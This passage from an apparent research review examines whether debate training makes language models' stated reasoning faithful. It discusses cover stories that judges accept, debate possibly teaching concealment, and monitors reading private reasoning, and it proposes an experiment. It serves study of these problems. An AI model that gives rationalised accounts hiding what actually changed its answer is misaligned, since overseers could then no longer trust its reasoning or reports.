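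The original debate proposal asked the judge to reward the most true and useful information, which could include exposing unfaithful reasoning. The judge would then have to recognize such reasoning, and people do this badly. In *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026), three people rated how faithful the reasoning in 200 answers was to the scientific evidence supplied. On a five-point scale, all three gave the same rating to 4.5% of the answers, when random ratings would have matched 4% of the time. The raters did better when they only had to say whether the reasoning contained an unsupported claim, though even the best pair agreed only moderately. They had no specialist training, so experts might do better.

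Shin also tested language models as auditors on 15 pieces of reasoning that the paper's theory predicts are unfaithful. Six models flagged 40% of them on average, while the human raters flagged none. But the set contained no faithful reasoning for comparison, so an auditor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

A developer can avoid these impressions by asking the judge a factual question, such as whether the answer would have been different without the user's remark. For a sample of debates, the developer can settle that question by running the model repeatedly with and without the remark, then check the judge's verdicts against the results.

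### Is candour the easiest defence?

Suppose the judge accepts a cover story with probability u if the opponent fails to expose it and x if the opponent succeeds. The judge accepts a candid account with probability c, and the opponent exposes a share e of cover stories. Candour then earns more when

c > (1 − e)u + ex, or equivalently e > (u − c)/(u − x)

With u = 0.8, x = 0.4 and c = 0.5, the opponent has to expose more than 75% of cover stories before the judge accepts candid accounts more often than cover stories. If the judge accepts only 30% of candid accounts, even exposing every cover story is not enough.

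When the judge scores only correctness, c is likely to be low. "I chose B because the user did" gives a judge almost no reason to believe B, so the truthful account scores lower than the textbook derivation would, and the reward discourages disclosure. The reward applies to the visible solution and not to the private reasoning, but training on one can affect the other.

The behaviour Kenton and colleagues observed gives little support to the hope that debate encourages candour. In the rebuttals that helped the weakened judge, the proposer answered attacks with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, and had not learned to defend itself by being open.

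A model can also avoid exposure by dropping the behavior that an opponent might expose. Kenton and colleagues told their proposer to give wrong answers, but it learned to ignore the instruction. Before that, it sometimes gave itself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The change is a good outcome, but it did not make the model more open about its influences. Similarly, the model in the physics example might stop deferring to the user, and a cue test would then have fewer changed answers on which to measure disclosure.

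Models argue more persuasively for what they already believe, according to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). This favours honesty about the answer but not about where it came from, because a debater may sincerely believe the answer is B only because of the user's remark.

### Does the habit carry over?

If debate taught a model to be candid, it would do so in text written for a judge. But a monitor would later read the model's private reasoning, which is rewarded based on the final verdict, regardless of what the reasoning contains. The disclosure methods described earlier had an easier task because they trained the same kind of text that researchers later tested.

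Gains in accuracy do seem to carry over from debates to problems the model solves alone. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a method that trains one model both to solve problems and to revise its solutions after reading a debate, and rewards verifiably correct answers. The model became more accurate in debates and on its own. But the training also rewarded its first, unaided answers, so the improvement on its own may not have come from debating.

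Other researchers train models on the debates themselves. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the training favoured responses that led to consensus, and the share of debates ending with all three agents in agreement rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. Some of that rise came from better formatting, as the share of responses that a program could not read fell from 11% to 0.6%. Agreement is also a poor measure of faithfulness, since three copies of a model can agree on B because the user's remark influenced all of them.

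Training on debate can also have harmful effects on other tasks. In *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that verifiers trained on debate transcripts can become less reliable on related questions while still performing as well on the monitored task.

### What happens to stated reasons in multi-agent debate

Several studies of multi-agent debate examine what models write as well as whether their answers are correct. They show how argument changes the reasons models give, but they involve no training, and none tests whether a chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer.

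In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) asked whether agents that agree on an answer also agree on the reasons. In their opening example, three agents all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how the drug works. Wang and Yang had three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answer medical questions, read one another's answers and respond. They split each agent's reasoning into steps and matched each step with the most similar one from another agent. One program flagged contradictions between matched steps, and another scored how similar the steps were in meaning.

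They also tested a structured protocol that required each agent to state a specific claim, cite a supporting medical fact, and say whether it was agreeing with, disagreeing with or extending a particular claim by another agent.

| Questions and protocol | Contradictions before → after | Similarity before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, ordinary debate | 10.4% → 3.5% | 0.801 → 0.787 |
| MedQA, structured debate | 11.7% → 9.8% | 0.835 → 0.912 |
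| MedThink-Bench, ordinary debate | 14.4% → 5.4% | 0.801 → 0.769 |
| MedThink-Bench, structured debate | 13.7% → 12.7% | 0.836 → 0.914 |

After an ordinary debate, the agents contradicted one another less, but their reasoning was also less alike. Wang and Yang suggest that the agents dropped disputed steps without replacing them with shared ones. In a sample of 100 MedThink-Bench questions, 5% of the agents that backed the majority answer after debating gave no reasoning steps. Ordinary debate left accuracy essentially unchanged.

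The fall in contradictions is uncertain because the analysis excludes questions on which the agents had no majority answer. Debate raised the share of such questions on MedQA from 0.4% to 15.2%. If each of them counted as wholly contradictory, the rate after debate would be 18.2%, higher than the 10.8% for agents that never debated. The fall in similarity is small, and on MedQA the combined alignment score did not differ significantly from that of agents answering independently. The effect was clearer on MedThink-Bench, and larger still there with a Llama model.

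The structured protocol had a bigger effect, only part of which came from its shared format. Removing the format's labels from the text reduced the effect by 6–10%, and the agents' reasoning also moved closer to reasoning written by experts, who had not used the format. The protocol is a promising way to make agents address one another's claims, but it may not make their reasoning more faithful. It instructs agents to change their answers only after seeing a better-supported claim or finding an error of their own. An agent that simply gave in to the majority would therefore have a reason to claim that a medical fact had changed its answer.

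Wang and Yang treat agreement between agents as separate from the faithfulness of each agent's reasoning. Two agents can give the same false account of how they reached an answer, and two agents that describe their reasoning truthfully can reach the same answer for different reasons.

### Does debate lose touch with the evidence?

Shin uses "faithful" to mean supported by the evidence supplied. A program breaks a response into single claims and compares each claim cᵢ with every passage e in the evidence E:

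sᵢ = maxₑ [ similarity(cᵢ, e) × entailed(cᵢ, e) ]

The second factor is 1 if the passage implies the claim and 0 otherwise. The response's score is the average of sᵢ over its claims. The table gives results for GPT-4o on checking 300 scientific claims.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.8% | 0.349 |
| Socratic chain of thought, no debate | 54.1% | 0.221 |
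| Debate (SocraSynth) | 48.1% | 0.213 |
| Debate with retrieval | 49.4% | 0.204 |
| Debate (DebateCV) | 51.7% | 0.200 |
| Debate reduced to a majority vote | 53.6% | 0.006 |
| Questioning that rechecks the evidence | 48.2% | 0.343 |

Shin's main example is DebateCV, which kept 88% of the direct answer's accuracy while its support score fell by 43%. The near-zero score for majority voting is much less informative, because the output was a verdict of about 30 characters with almost no reasoning to score. The Socratic chain of thought is the strongest evidence against blaming debate, because its score fell by 37% without any debate. Any procedure that gets a model to elaborate may cause part of the loss.

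Shin explains the loss with the data-processing inequality, a theorem about information passing through a series of steps. If Oᵗ is what the agents write in round t, and each round depends only on the one before, then

E → O⁰ → O¹ → O² → …

I(E; Oᵗ⁺¹) ≤ I(E; Oᵗ)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. People passing on a message they have heard only second-hand cannot add accurate detail about the original, and the same is true of agents that have lost sight of the evidence.

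The mathematics is sound, but the assumption often fails. In many debates the evidence stays in the prompt, so each new statement can draw on E directly and the inequality no longer holds. Shin recognizes this, and proves that information cannot fall when each round keeps the earlier text and adds something written with access to the evidence. The loss also disappears if the agents merely keep a full transcript. If A is a new statement based only on that transcript, then

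I(E; Oᵗ, A) = I(E; Oᵗ)

The new statement adds no information about the evidence, but the earlier statements remain available. Information is lost only when a round replaces or compresses them.

Shin's data fit the theory only in part. Across the rounds of the SocraSynth debate, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.156 to 0.125 and then rose slightly, roughly as predicted. But the first-round score of 0.156, from before the debaters had exchanged arguments, was already far below the 0.349 for answering directly. Most of the shortfall therefore needs another explanation, perhaps the instruction to argue a case. Adding retrieval to a debate did not help either, although fresh evidence should have. That comparison is hard to interpret because retrieval also lowered a single model's score, to 0.301.

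The procedure that rechecks the evidence at every step recovered nearly all of the support score. It answers its own questions from retrieved passages, without seeing the original claim or the earlier reasoning, much like the separate contexts in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' question decomposition. This helps anyone who needs sourced claims, but a well-sourced argument can still be a rationalization. Shin suggests that models often recall a verdict from training and that debate changes only the justification. If so, better citations would improve the justification, but it still wouldn't mention the real source of the verdict. In the physics example, the textbook derivation would score well if the textbook were used as evidence.

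### Arguing without changing position

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested whether expressed disagreement accompanies a change of view. Two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. Before each turn, the speaker received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to test the other's position, or neither.

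The instruction largely determined how much the models said they agreed. Across committees, they reported strong agreement in 71–96% of friendly turns and 10–19% of hostile ones. But 92–97% of their chosen options were the same at the end of a debate as at the start.

Qian then privately told some models to oppose the message they were answering. Without that instruction, 52% of the same replies had reported strong agreement. Among the models that received these replies, the share of responses leaning towards disagreement rose from 26% to 76%. These models changed their chosen option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

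These are opinion questions with no correct answer, so keeping an answer is not a failure. Qian did not check whether the replies acknowledged the instruction, which would have made this a test of faithfulness. The results still matter for debate training, because a proposer can concede points without changing its answer, and a critic rewarded for opposition can object to positions it would otherwise endorse. A judge therefore cannot assume that the critic believes its objections.

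### Training models to resist bad reasoning

Two other forms of self-play train a model to cope with misleading arguments. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe one, the Critic-Discernment Game, in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*. A prover solves a problem and then receives a critique. It has to correct its errors if the critique is helpful and keep its correct answer if the critique is misleading. The training improved mathematical reasoning, self-correction and the detection of errors in individual steps.

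Wang and colleagues describe this as helping models understand their own reasoning. But a prover could also succeed by ignoring the critique and solving the problem again, which doesn't require knowing why it gave its first answer. The game doesn't reward the prover for saying what influenced it. It resembles consistency training, which taught a model to ignore cues, but the model didn't mention the cues it later learned to follow.

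Guided Adversarial Self-Play (GASP) puts the misleading material inside the model's own chain of thought. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, start with a problem the model solves reliably and keep the opening of a correct solution. One copy of the model, the polluter, rewrites roughly the next tenth of the solution to include a plausible error. Another copy continues from the corrupted text and gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The polluter's rewards are reversed.

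At first the model almost never recovers from a corrupted passage, so the reward gives it little to learn from. GASP therefore has the model write a repair with both the clean and corrupted passages in view, then trains it to produce that repair from the corrupted passage alone. Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters became better at finding and repairing errors, and often more accurate on ordinary problems too.

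This success would probably lower a model's score on Lanham and colleagues' mistake-insertion test, though this is an inference from what GASP rewards, not a reported result. Suppose that before training, a model follows 50 out of 100 inserted mistakes, openly repairs 30 and ignores 20. After training, it follows 15, openly repairs 65 and ignores 20. The share of changed answers falls from 50% to 15%, even though the model disregards its written reasoning as often as before.

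Separately counting the cases where the model openly corrects an error would remove most of this problem. It would also show whether the model corrects errors in writing or silently, which the reward doesn't distinguish as long as the answer is right. Debate training needs the same separate count, because a proposer that learns to withstand false critiques may also learn to withstand inserted mistakes.

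### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test would train copies of one reasoning model in several ways and then examine their private reasoning on ordinary questions. The training questions should be hard enough that the model is often unsure. Half of the prompts would include a cue, and the cue would be right half the time on questions with four options. Following the cue would then sometimes help the model answer correctly, so the cue would still have some influence for the model to disclose.

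| Training | Opponent | Who sees answers from runs without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reinforcement learning | None | Nobody |
| Consultancy | None | Nobody |
| Debate | Critic | Nobody |
| Informed debate | Critic | The critic |
| Informed consultancy | None | The judge |

Outcome reinforcement learning would base its rewards on the known answers. In the other four versions, the same frozen judge would decide whether the answer is correct and whether the visible explanation identifies what changed the answer. No reward would depend on the private reasoning. Informed debate adds both an opponent and new information, and the information alone might be enough, so the comparison also needs informed consultancy. A further debate run, with a judge that scores only correctness, would show how much the results depend on the judge's instructions.

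Every version should get the same total computation, including what is used to generate the critic's and judge's text and to do the extra runs without the cue. Debate would then leave less computation for training the proposer, so the researchers should also compare the models after equal numbers of proposer updates. Each version needs several training runs, perhaps five, because a difference between single runs could be due to luck rather than the method.

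The tests should use new questions and new kinds of cue, with no mention of a debate or a judge. The main measure would be how often the private reasoning cites the cue as a reason for the answer when repeated runs show that the cue changed it. The researchers would also count how often the reasoning falsely cites the cue when the answer matches it but does not depend on it. They would change the cue's value inside the reasoning to see whether the answer changes to match, and record accuracy and the share of answers that the cues change. Detecting a rise in the main measure from 40% to 50%, with the usual 80% chance of success, requires about 385 influenced answers in each of two groups. If cues change 16% of answers, each group needs about 2,400 questions, and more if the training runs differ widely.

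| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Debate raises disclosure more than consultancy does, without more false confessions | Debate makes reasoning more faithful |
| Only informed debate raises disclosure | The critic could not detect the influence unaided |
| Informed consultancy does as well as informed debate | The information helped and the opponent was unnecessary |
| Disclosure rises only in the visible explanation | Candour did not carry over |
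| Disclosure and false confessions rise together | The model learned a confession template |
| Cues change fewer answers, but disclosure among those answers is the same | The model is harder to sway but no more open |
| Disclosure falls while cues change as many answers as before | Debate taught concealment |

A pilot could test the first two premises without any training. Researchers would collect 200 answers that match a cue, half of them caused by it, and ask an untrained critic to identify which ones the cue caused, both with and without the answers from the clean runs. A judge would then rule on each accusation. If the critic does no better than chance without the clean runs, ordinary debate is unlikely to reward candour about these cues until the critic learns to detect them. If the judge also rejects accurate accusations from a critic that has seen the clean runs, the researchers should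 fix the judge before training any models.
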